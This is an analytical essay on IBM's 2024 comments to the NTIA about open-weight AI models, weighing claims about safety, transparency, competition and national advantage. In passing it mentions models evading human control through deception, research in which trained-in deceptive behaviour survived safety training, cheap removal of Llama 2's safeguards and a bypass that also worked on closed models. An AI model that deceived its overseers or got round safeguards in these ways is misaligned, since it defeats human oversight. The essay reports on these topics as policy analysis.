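# IBM's 2024 comments to the NTIA on open-weight AI models

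## The NTIA inquiry and what IBM filed

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models that anyone can download. Meta, Mistral and several other developers were publishing such models, while OpenAI and others sold access to theirs but kept the models private. Several hundred companies, nonprofits, researchers and individuals replied. IBM's reply asked the government to protect what it calls open innovation, meaning AI development in which many organisations share and build on each other's models, code and tools. The NTIA reported to President Biden in July 2024 and recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being.

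### What a developer gives away with the weights

The inquiry focused on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights file and some fairly ordinary code can run the model.

An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. A closed model's developer keeps the weights, and others use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the inquiry, describes three consequences of releasing a model's weights.

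Outsiders can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original developer neglected. They can also shrink it or merge it with another model, neither of which requires new data. These changes, including harmful ones, cost far less than training a model from scratch. The NTIA cites an experiment by Gade and colleagues (2023), who put the cost of removing the safety features from one version of Meta's Llama 2 at under $200, with the model's performance intact. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the developers of those models can still filter what people send in.

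The developer also loses control of the model and can no longer see what people do with it. A hosting site can take the file down, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. Mistral, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could withdraw it. OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to prefer closed models, told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to catch and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running those models on their own hardware.

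Open weights also let people run a model on their own hardware or on rented machines, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending its records to the developer. The same privacy makes misuse harder to detect.

### Open weights and open source

The NTIA treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can release a model's weights, code, training data and documentation to different people on different terms. A developer might give the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. It might also widen access in stages, pausing to check for problems, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. A company can also build a closed product on top of an open-weight model.

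"Open source" normally means more than open weights. IBM's *What is open-source AI?*, an undated explainer on the company's website, says that the weights let outsiders examine the finished model, but without the training data or training code they cannot scrutinise or recreate how the developer made it. There was no agreed definition of open-source AI when the NTIA opened its inquiry. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was still working on one. Its *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* says it wrote to the NTIA to draw attention to that work.

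### The executive order and the request for comment

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to seek public comment and then report to the President on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights.

The order's definition of that term has several parts. The developer must have trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and be useful across a wide range of contexts. And it must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The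 order gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception or concealment

Technical safeguards do not take a model out of the category. For open-weight models that seems right, given how cheaply people can remove them.

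The size requirement is a weaker part of the definition. By the time the NTIA reported, Meta had released a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, yet only the Llama 2 model met the definition. Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins, seemed to the NTIA to fit most of the definition, but it had only about 7 billion parameters.

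NTIA posted its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on its website on 21 February 2024 and published it in the Federal Register on 26 February. Comments were due in docket NTIA-2023-0009 by 27 March, thirty days after the Federal Register publication. The agency asked some forty questions, including how many holders a set of weights must have to count as "widely available", how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release. It also asked how the risks of open-weight models compare with those of closed models and other software, and what open weights do for competition, research and safety.

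IBM's main themes were already in the NTIA's background text, so the agency was not a hostile reader. The NTIA wrote there that open-weight models could promote competition in downstream markets and allow more oversight by outside experts, and it discussed benefits for several paragraphs before turning to risks.

The NTIA counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative gives the number as 362, and neither explains the difference.

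### Marginal risk

Most of the argument in the docket depends on what one compares open-weight models with. The NTIA chose to assess marginal risk: the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. It applied the same test to benefits. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is greater for dual-use foundation models with widely available weights than for dual-use foundation models without them.
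2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the dual-use definition.
3. It comes from models whose weights developers will release in future, over and above the models already in circulation.

The agency added the last condition because nobody can "un-release" weights, and it considers that condition most relevant to policies that would restrict them.

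Nonconsensual sexual images of real people meet the first condition, because the operator of a closed image generator can refuse to make them, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the filter. They fail the second because people make them with models well below 10 billion parameters, the figure the NTIA uses in practice for the order's "tens of billions". On the third, the weights of capable image generators are already in circulation, so a new model would add to the risk only if it made the abuse noticeably easier or worse. One of the best-documented harms of open weights is therefore not a marginal risk in the NTIA's sense, and restricting large future models would do little about it. The agency still discussed the problem under societal risks.

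The test favors release because each new open-weight model raises the baseline for judging the next one. Ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot, without any single release seeming risky enough to stop. The NTIA recognized some of this danger, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. It also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

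Commenters generally accepted the marginal-risk approach. The NTIA's endnote quotes Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub and a dozen or so others in support. It doesn't quote IBM, but the agency presents the list as examples, so the omission is weak evidence about IBM's position.

### IBM's comment

A search for the full text of IBM's comment turned up only second-hand accounts, which omit its date and signatory. The fuller of the two is the NTIA's report, which quotes the comment twice and cites it two more times. One citation is to page 8, so the comment is at least eight pages long.

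According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, IBM wanted the government to preserve and prioritise "the critical benefits of open innovation ecosystems for AI", including greater AI safety, national competitiveness, democratization (wider access to the technology) and transparency.

The NTIA's citations give a little more detail. The table pairs each one with the question in the request that it seems to answer. These pairings are inferred from the subject matter, and IBM may have organised its comment differently.

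| Page of IBM's comment | The NTIA's use of it | Closest question in the request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Citation for the point that monitoring weapons or cyber risks may require agencies with different expertise to work together | What role should the government take in setting risk metrics and standards? |
| 5 | Quotation on lower barriers to entry | What do open weights offer for competition and innovation? |
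| 6 | Quotation on outside evaluation of models | How can open weights improve safety, and which components do evaluators need? |
| 8 | Citation for the need for international cooperation | What should the US prioritise in working with other countries? |

On page 5, IBM calls lower barriers to entry "the most obvious benefit of an open ecosystem". It argues that small and large firms and research institutions could develop competitive products without upfront costs that might otherwise keep them out. The passage treats weights as one of the "technical resources" that an open ecosystem makes available, so it covers a broader subject than the NTIA had asked about. IBM's case is easier to make for open ecosystems than for releasing a particular dual-use model, because evidence that open ecosystems are good for business does not settle whether a developer should publish that model's weights.

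The passage on page 6 is more careful than the Open Source Initiative's summary suggests. IBM writes that safety "can" depend, "in some contexts", on whether a range of outsiders can examine a model for vulnerabilities and undesirable behaviour. Without "deep access", which includes access to the weights, IBM expects their evaluations to be severely limited. This claim concerns what evaluators need and leaves open whether everyone else should have the weights too.

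Pages 4 and 8 are harder to interpret because the NTIA cites them without quoting. The citations suggest that IBM discussed how government should organise its work on AI risk as well as listing benefits, but they do not show what IBM proposed. It is also unclear from this evidence whether IBM opposed every restriction on weights. Other commenters were more direct, according to the Open Source Initiative's summaries. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level", and the Software Alliance, a trade group, asked the NTIA to avoid restricting open-weight models. The summary of IBM's comments contains nothing that explicit, but it is only one sentence and could easily have left such a position out.

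### IBM's stake and the AI Alliance

IBM sells software and consulting to other businesses. Its watsonx platform, launched in 2023, let customers use IBM's own Granite language models or open-weight models from other developers, including Meta's Llama 2. IBM had a commercial interest in the outcome because a rule against publishing weights would have reduced the supply of models it could offer. Its own record of openness was mixed at the comment deadline. It had openly released a model for Earth-observation data with NASA, a release the NTIA cites in its report, but it did not publish the weights of its Granite models for writing code until May 2024.

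The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, also filed a comment. The Alliance is a group of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI development. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it wanted independent, evidence-based research on reliable ways to assess marginal risk, and regulation shaped by the results. It also called for risk management frameworks for the responsible development of open-weight models, and asked the government to balance regulation against the benefits of wider access and economic growth. The Alliance's approach is closer to the NTIA's own method than anything in the known parts of IBM's comment. The Alliance's later *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* describes the submission as an argument for the benefits of "open-source AI models and shared research frameworks".

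## Does openness make AI safer and more transparent?

The known passages of IBM's 2024 comment do not contain a full argument that openness makes AI safer. IBM says there that safety can depend on outside scrutiny, which is severely limited without access to the weights. It went further a year later in its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a letter of 28 February 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation. Together the two documents suggest an argument with four premises. The division into steps is a reconstruction, not IBM's own:

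1. Releasing a model's weights lets more people examine the model.
2. More examiners find more of its faults.
3. Someone then fixes those faults in the models that people use.
4. The resulting gain in safety is larger than the harm from any misuse that the release adds.

The 2024 comment supports the claim about access and, more weakly, the claim about finding faults. The rest comes from the 2025 letter, in which IBM writes that open models attract scrutiny from a larger community, making it more likely "that bias and vulnerabilities are identified and patched". IBM does not weigh this gain against misuse in any detail. It says that the risks of open weights are not clearly defined or backed by robust evidence, and that any conclusion about managing them is therefore premature.

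### Letting outsiders in

A researcher using an API can study only a closed model's outputs. With the weights, the researcher can also examine the calculations inside the model, alter parts of it, or fine-tune it and compare the versions. The NTIA found that this lets academics, nonprofits and individuals do safety research without having models of their own. Its examples include research on interpretability (how a model's internals produce its behaviour) and on failures of watermarking. Meta's Llama 2 supported research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, although OpenAI had introduced the method.

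Some of this work also applies to closed models. The NTIA mentions a way to bypass Llama 2's safeguards that also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders learned of a weakness in these closed models by studying an open-weight one. The agency points out that attackers can learn the same way.

The NTIA is more definite about bias, finding that open weights significantly improve testing for discrimination. It compares such testing to the civil rights community's long history of collaborative testing, citing the Justice Department's fair housing programme. Google told the agency that researchers had used BERT, an open language model, to demonstrate a way to reduce gender bias. But a company can also remove a model's protections against bias by fine-tuning it, and the NTIA did not decide which effect is larger.

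None of this shows that the general public needs the weights. RAND, a research organisation, told the NTIA that "structured access", in which the developer controls who can do what with a model, could provide many of the benefits of release with less of the risk. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, argued that protected access for independent researchers could provide the benefits of outside evaluation. IBM's 2024 comments on "deep access" are compatible with that arrangement. But a developer who chooses the examiners can exclude researchers likely to be critical and overlook others who would have had something to contribute. That is a real drawback, though it does not obviously justify releasing every model.

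### Finding the faults

Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, repeats the traditional arguments for open-source software that programmers who can read the code can look for hidden back doors, and that more programmers find and fix more bugs. He also repeats a caveat from a paper about open-source AI that audits improve safety only to the extent that people have the resources and incentives to carry them out.

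Open weights let anyone examine a model, but doing so takes skilled people, computing power and a reason to bother. A well-known model from Meta may get plenty of scrutiny while an obscure fine-tuned version of it gets none. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, told the NTIA that "the default state is obscurity" even for content that anyone can find online.

Weights are also harder to read than code. A programmer can often find the faulty line in a program, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that mean little individually. The NTIA says one obstacle to outside evaluation is the difficulty of describing how models can fail. It also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to be deceptive and found that the behaviour remained after safety training.

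When more people examine a model, they probably find more of its faults. RAND told the NTIA the same, again by analogy with open-source software. Neither the NTIA nor the known parts of IBM's comment estimate how many more faults they find.

### Fixing a model after people have copied it

IBM relies on the comparison with open-source software most heavily when discussing repair. In an April press release, IBM (2026) described open foundations, combined with "serious governance, active maintenance, and broad scrutiny", as the most reliable model for secure software and argued that the same logic increasingly applies to AI models. IBM also signed an open letter with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. AI News reports that the letter centres on a comparison with the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Withers (2024) was more guarded in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written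 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He granted that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software but drew important distinctions between the two.

When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers usually publish a corrected version. Nobody can force users to install it, but most want to because the flaw exposes them to attack. The developer of an open-weight model can likewise publish corrected weights, and a company running the old model can switch to them. But the old copies stay in circulation, and some people keep them because they like the model as it was.

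The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government and critical infrastructure networks, told the NTIA that some harms are unwelcome to whoever deploys a model, such as a security hole in a model that an infrastructure company uses, while others are intended by the deployer. The NTIA thought the unwelcome kind easier to prevent. CISA expected responsibly developed open models to be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public cannot audit. IBM therefore had support from a security agency as well as from companies with a commercial interest.

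Open weights can make unwelcome harms easier to repair. David Zax, a staff writer at IBM, describes vLLM-Hook, a tool for tracing errors inside open-weight models. In his example, a model works well 99% of the time but confuses a bank's product with a rival's the other 1%. The user uploads instances of the error, and the tool finds the connections that seem to cause it and applies a fix. A bank using a closed model would have to work around the error or wait for the developer to fix it. The NTIA describes a similar case in which a company building a therapy chatbot adds filters for harmful mental health content that a general-purpose developer might not think of. These repairs protect the customers of whoever makes them but don't change other copies of the model.

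Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, is a worse case. The NTIA cites 2023 research from the Stanford Internet Observatory that found documented child sexual abuse material in the model's training data. Outside researchers had found the problem, but they could not correct the copies that people had already downloaded. The agency reports that the model can produce such material and that developers have built apps on fine-tuned versions of the model.

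The developer of a closed model can replace the model behind its API, which gives every user the correction at once, including users who don't want it. IBM's claim about patching therefore holds only for faults that users want fixed, and not for those that someone wants to exploit, which matter most for dual-use models.

### Safeguards and monitoring

Developers commonly protect models with output filters, lists of forbidden topics, and checks for prompts designed to defeat the other safeguards. People with the weights can easily remove these protections. A closed model's developer can screen what users send and add safety examples to any fine-tuning it allows, but the NTIA found that neither measure works reliably on a model whose weights are public.

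Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model is not a lasting solution either. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA about Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins. Within a month of its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, but the case supported the centre's argument that a developer's decision to omit dangerous capabilities "is far from final".

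IBM replies that open weights help researchers build better safeguards. Its 2025 letter gives the example of "self-destructing models", a technique from Henderson and colleagues that makes a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. IBM says the work was possible only because the researchers had open weights for cutting-edge models. However, their experiment used a small BERT-style model, so it is weak evidence for releasing the most capable models. The NTIA, which cites the same work, judged that technical understanding of how well different safeguards perform was still limited.

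A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the ability to monitor its use. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, lists this loss among the reasons for keeping parts of a system closed, along with reduced power to intervene or revoke access. OpenAI's comment cited state-backed hackers whom it had disrupted with Microsoft. They had been using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The NTIA concluded that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available, though these hackers may have just wanted the best models of the time. The case shows that monitoring can catch malicious users, but not how many of them continue with an open-weight model afterwards.

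IBM told the White House that the NTIA's report affirmed the "value and safety" of open AI technologies, which overstates the agency's findings. The NTIA did not decide whether open weights do more to advance safety research than to increase misuse, or whether they help cyberdefence more than cyberattack.

### Biological and cyber misuse, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks than they could already find on the Internet. But on the same page it called the comparison between open models and sources such as search engines unclear, and said that future models with better multi-step reasoning might pose a risk. The agency repeatedly cited a RAND study in which testers played attackers. IBM also cited RAND, for the claim that leading models gave bad actors no biological advantage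 over simple Google searches. The Johns Hopkins centre warned that none of the small studies so far had tested dual-use models deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) also found little effect in a more practical test, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits the NTIA's point that making a pathogen takes expertise and equipment as well as information. But the trial cannot rule out a small effect, and it used models from mid-2025. It also did not test how much releasing model weights adds to the help that AI gives.

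Developers have nevertheless become more cautious about their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company took this precaution based on its judgment of the model's capability, not on any observed harm.

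The evidence on cyberattacks has changed more. In 2024 the NTIA thought open weights might add most in the near term to phishing and other ways of deceiving people, and it called the marginal cyber risk unclear. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

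That episode involved only a closed model, but it matters for open ones because anyone could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model of the same ability. The NTIA expected open models to gain the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss, which the company was about to release with open weights, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. The researchers thought gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. This test is close to a direct measurement of marginal risk, and its results favoured release. However, it is more than a year old, and it came from the company that wanted to release the model.

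IBM sees AI's growing hacking ability as a reason for more openness. In response to Mythos, it said that the risks were real, but that opacity could no longer be "the organizing principle for safety" once AI became critical infrastructure. Defenders gain from weights they can run themselves, since their sensitive data stays in-house. But Anthropic's programme gave some defenders a head start, while publishing the weights would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. IBM's position holds only if the defenders left out of such a programme would gain more from open weights than attackers would. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety and withhold them where there is a credible threat of misuse.

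### What weights leave hidden

IBM presents transparency as a benefit separate from safety, and a model can be transparent without being safe. The NTIA considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing of foundation models but insufficient for more exhaustive testing. Testers can use weights to study what a model does, but they learn much less from them about how it came to behave that way.

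Training data fills part of that gap. To tell whether a model memorised a passage or composed it, researchers need to know whether the passage was in the training data. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini, who studied how much of their training text language models memorise, said their work would have been impossible without the Pile, a public dataset from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models. EleutherAI quoted this statement to the NTIA. According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI also recommended examining training data for signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use.

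In *Open Source Wins*, David Cox, IBM Research's vice-president for AI models, says that it can be easy to poison a model by training it on compromised data, and that open development solves this security problem because everyone knows what the training sets were. "Solves" is too strong, since someone still has to find the bad material among what may be trillions of words, but people outside the company can't look for it without access to the data.

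Training code shows what the developer optimised the model to do. According to the Open Source Initiative, MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, argued that people need open data and code as well as weights to understand what a safety benchmark measures. A model may score well because it is safe or because its developer trained it for the benchmark, and people may not be able to tell which from the weights alone.

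IBM seems to accept that weights are only part of transparency. Cox says the company publishes how it trained its models and on what data. In its 2025 letter, IBM calls tracing the sources of training data a better way to build trust than restricting access to weights. IBM favours rules that would let the government require a developer to disclose the datasets behind a high-risk system, but the 2025 letter opposes mandatory third-party audits and prefers voluntary assessments by the companies themselves. That position is hard to reconcile with IBM's emphasis on outside evaluation a year earlier.

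## Does openness strengthen competition and national competitiveness?

IBM's economic case is that open weights make AI products cheaper to build, spread power among more firms, and help the United States compete with rival countries. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a start-up might save a lot of money by using an open model from a dominant company or a Chinese one.

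### The cost of building a product

IBM argued in 2024 that open ecosystems spare firms "steep, and potentially prohibitive, upfront costs." This is true only if training a capable model costs more than newcomers can afford, a released model is good enough for what they want to sell, and they can pay to run it.

The NTIA accepted most of this. It classes AI models with books and television shows as information goods, which cost a lot to make and little to copy. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train. If a developer releases the weights of such a model, other companies can build on it without spending that money themselves.

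A company that pays for a closed model also avoids the cost of training one, so using an open model instead saves it only what the closed model's developer charges above the cost of running the model. Open weights also give the company some protection, because it keeps the weights it has downloaded. With a closed model, the NTIA notes, the developer may cut off API access to a start-up that threatens it, and a firm that has built a product around one API may have to rebuild the product to stop using that API.

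Suppose a small firm sells a customer-support tool that processes a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, between May and September 2025. According to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents. Suppose also that renting a suitable machine and paying for part of an engineer's time to maintain it costs $6,000 a month, and that the machine can handle ten times the firm's current volume.

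| Option | Monthly cost at 1 billion tokens | Monthly cost at 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | $1,860 | $18,600 |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | $230 | $2,300 |
| Open-weight model on the firm's rented machine | $6,000 | $6,000 |

At the firm's current size, downloading the weights and running the model on its own machine is the most expensive choice. This becomes cheaper than the closed model at about 3.2 billion tokens a month, but never cheaper than the hosting company, which would charge $2,300 for all the tokens the machine can handle. Most small firms would therefore do best to pay someone else to run the open-weight model, unless they have to keep their data in-house. If the firm spends $30,000 adapting and retesting its product for the switch, the $1,630 it saves each month will cover that in about a year and a half.

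The price gap in dollars has since narrowed. In November 2026, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published a report on business AI based mainly on a survey of 400 US decision-makers. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the report's average prices as about 70 cents per million tokens for closed models and 13 cents for open ones. These averages may not be strictly comparable with OpenRouter's, but at those prices the example firm would save only $570 a month and need more than four years to recover the cost of switching.

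Heavy users have more to gain from switching to open-weight models, and AI agents are turning many firms into heavy users. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that its price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but that agents use far more tokens per task. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on model access than on salaries. In June 2026 it changed its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model, and its running costs fell by about 95%, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Lindy said the new model succeeded as often as the old one but was slightly slower.

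Nagle and Yue estimate that users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever these are at least as good. That is probably too high as a forecast, because they extrapolate from a marketplace that handles about 1% of spending and leave out switching costs. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Still, it seems right that switching would save money, and firms like Lindy report the same.

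Customisation, the other saving that advocates of open weights often mention, is still rare. According to Menlo, only 10% of AI developers train models further for their own purposes, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those developers rely on outside partners to do it.

### Whether power spreads

Cheaper products would weaken the largest AI companies only if users of open-weight models took business from them and the companies' power came mainly from holding weights, rather than from computing power, data, staff or existing customers. In the known passages of its 2024 comments, IBM says only that small firms could compete. IBM went further in its 2025 letter, warning that giving up an open ecosystem for the sake of safety would let "only a select few firms" hoard the benefits of innovation.

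The NTIA expected open weights to make the market for AI applications more competitive, because start-ups could build chatbots, search engines or legal tools on someone else's model. It thought they would probably have little effect on the market for the most advanced models, because competing there still requires enormous computing resources.

The agency compared a public project with a private one to show the scale. The proposed National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data, had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion in 2024 on processors alone, buying 350,000 at a modest $20,000 each. That is about sixteen times the public project's average yearly budget. Leading universities had only hundreds of these processors.

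Meta was also one of the main suppliers of open weights. A start-up that built on its Llama models avoided depending on OpenAI but relied on Meta to keep paying for new versions. The NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look diverse while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. IBM seems to accept part of this. In its 2025 letter, it asked the government to fund the research resource and develop a national compute strategy, which would be unnecessary if open weights were enough.

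The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the NTIA's expectation for advanced models. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of US business spending on AI, up from 50% in 2025. Open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%, but they are so cheap that they accounted for only 4% of spending on models. The investment firm a16z, which had argued for open models in the NTIA inquiry, surveyed 100 large companies and found "an emerging oligopoly" (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

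Spending records from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, are consistent with this. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts the share of AI-buying businesses that used platforms for open-source and Chinese models at 5.8% in June 2026, and Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives 6.1% for July. Anthropic had 42.4% of businesses in June and OpenAI had 39.5%. The firms on the open-model platforms do not look much like the struggling newcomers in IBM's argument. Their median AI spending in June was $248 per employee, roughly 23 times that of the typical AI-buying business, and Ramp found no sign that they were dropping OpenAI or Anthropic.

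The figures rule out the claim that open weights have so far broken up the market for leading models, but they don't show that open weights have failed to help competition. Without them, the three leaders might have had a larger share or charged more. Some buyers also want open weights to reduce their risk. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that one attraction was avoiding the risk that an AI lab would launch a competing product.

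### Openness as a business strategy

A company can also use openness to dominate a market. The NTIA describes how a developer might release a model early so that others adopt its technology, improve it for free and find it hard to switch. Competitors then struggle to enter the market, and the developer can sell licences later. One of the NTIA's sources makes this argument about TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free AI programming tools from Google and Facebook, which gave the two companies outside research and engineers already trained in their systems. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warned the agency that a developer might drop its commitment to openness once it had what it wanted.

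IBM is in a different position from Meta or Google. Its Granite models are not among the five families that account for 97% of US business spending on open models in Menlo's figures, so IBM is hardly setting the standard. Its interest lies in the products and services customers buy to use with a model, and cheap models leave customers more money for hosting, consulting and compliance. IBM's *Digital Policy Agenda for Europe* (2024) promotes watsonx.governance, a product that helps organisations prepare for AI regulation, and since 2019 IBM has owned Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software. IBM also sells help with tailoring and deploying AI, and it told the White House that companies should compete on "how well they can tailor and deploy AI".

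Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024) listed IBM among the winners from the NTIA's decision and Google and OpenAI among the losers. In the same story, IBM's research director, Darío Gil, called on the government to invest faster in adopting open-source AI. Such investment could bring IBM business.

IBM could fairly answer that everyone in this debate has an interest. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and a16z cautioned the NTIA about claims of risk from companies that want protection from competition. IBM could also point out that its *The National Strategy to Secure 5G Implementation Plan* (2020) urged the NTIA to promote open standards for the benefit of small and large US firms, years before the argument over model weights. But this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because IBM's *Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund Implementation* (2023) asked for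 support for open mobile-network technology while describing IBM as a leader in it. IBM's consistent support for openness may therefore reflect its own interests.

IBM's best reply is that selling services around open weights gives it little power to lock customers in. A customer who dislikes IBM's prices can take the same weights to another supplier, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. This is a good answer for the model itself, but a weaker one for the software and consulting around it, where a customer may have years of records and custom code. IBM's motive also does not affect whether the start-up in the example saves money.

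### American models abroad

All that is known of what IBM's 2024 comment said about national competitiveness is a phrase in the Open Source Initiative's summary. IBM argues in its 2025 letter that the more developers build on American open models, the more technological power will sit "within America's sphere of influence". This assumes that American open models are good enough for foreign developers to choose, that their choice gives the United States influence, and that this influence is worth more than what rival countries gain from the same weights.

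The NTIA saw advantages for the United States in open weights. Countries with free access to good US models might not bother to develop their own, developing countries might use fewer models from US adversaries, and the United States would have more say over international norms. But the agency worried that rivals would also download the weights, use them in military and intelligence work such as target recognition and drone swarms, where the developer could not monitor them, and spend the money they saved on training on other things. Chinese labs had already used Llama's architecture and training process to train models with similar performance. The NTIA could not say how much this openness helped US rivals.

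A developer cannot publish weights for Kenya and withhold them from China. IBM proposes controlling hardware exports instead, for example by limiting how many processors a target country can run together in one data centre. Rivals need processors to use a model at scale, but one purpose of the chip controls is to make training advanced models difficult, and a country that downloads the finished weights does not need to train the model. IBM's letter does not address this problem.

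The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7, finds a positive and statistically significant relationship between open-source AI activity and economic growth in 33 countries, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. It measures activity by contributions on GitHub, which mostly reflect work on software rather than the release of weights. Fast-growing economies may also simply have more programmers with time to contribute. Even if openness does cause growth, a benefit that all 33 countries share would not give any of them an advantage over the others.

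### The Chinese lead in open-weight models

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and they were only slightly behind the best closed American ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in July were all Chinese and open-weight, made by Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the first full week of November, Chinese models handled 55% of OpenRouter's tokens.

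American businesses also buy Chinese models, which received 89% of their spending on open models in Menlo's figures. Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%, compared with 7% for Llama. But open models make up only 4% of what these businesses spend on models. Most of the profit does not go to the Chinese developers, according to 凤凰网科技. Anyone can host an open-weight model and charge for running it.

These facts undermine IBM's assumption that the world would choose American open models. But they support its view of how adoption works, since cheap and capable open models did win users abroad. Nagle draws the conclusion IBM would want, that poorer countries will turn to open models and that American influence may shrink if those models come only from China. He told Eastwood that the United States might benefit from investing in its own models to compete.

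It is less clear how much influence comes with adoption. Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi that an American company runs on its own servers. It decided how to train that version and decides what goes into the next one, but this gives it only limited power. If downloading Kimi does not bring a company in Ohio under Chinese influence, then downloading Llama does little to bring a company in Nairobi under American influence. American firms also gain from Chinese openness. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, has built on a Chinese open model.

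The case for restricting American weights now applies mainly to models clearly stronger than anything yet released, because releasing their weights would give away the lead American companies have over China. Rivals with good open models of their own have little use for American models of the same quality, so withholding those would mainly leave American and foreign buyers with fewer alternatives to Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek.

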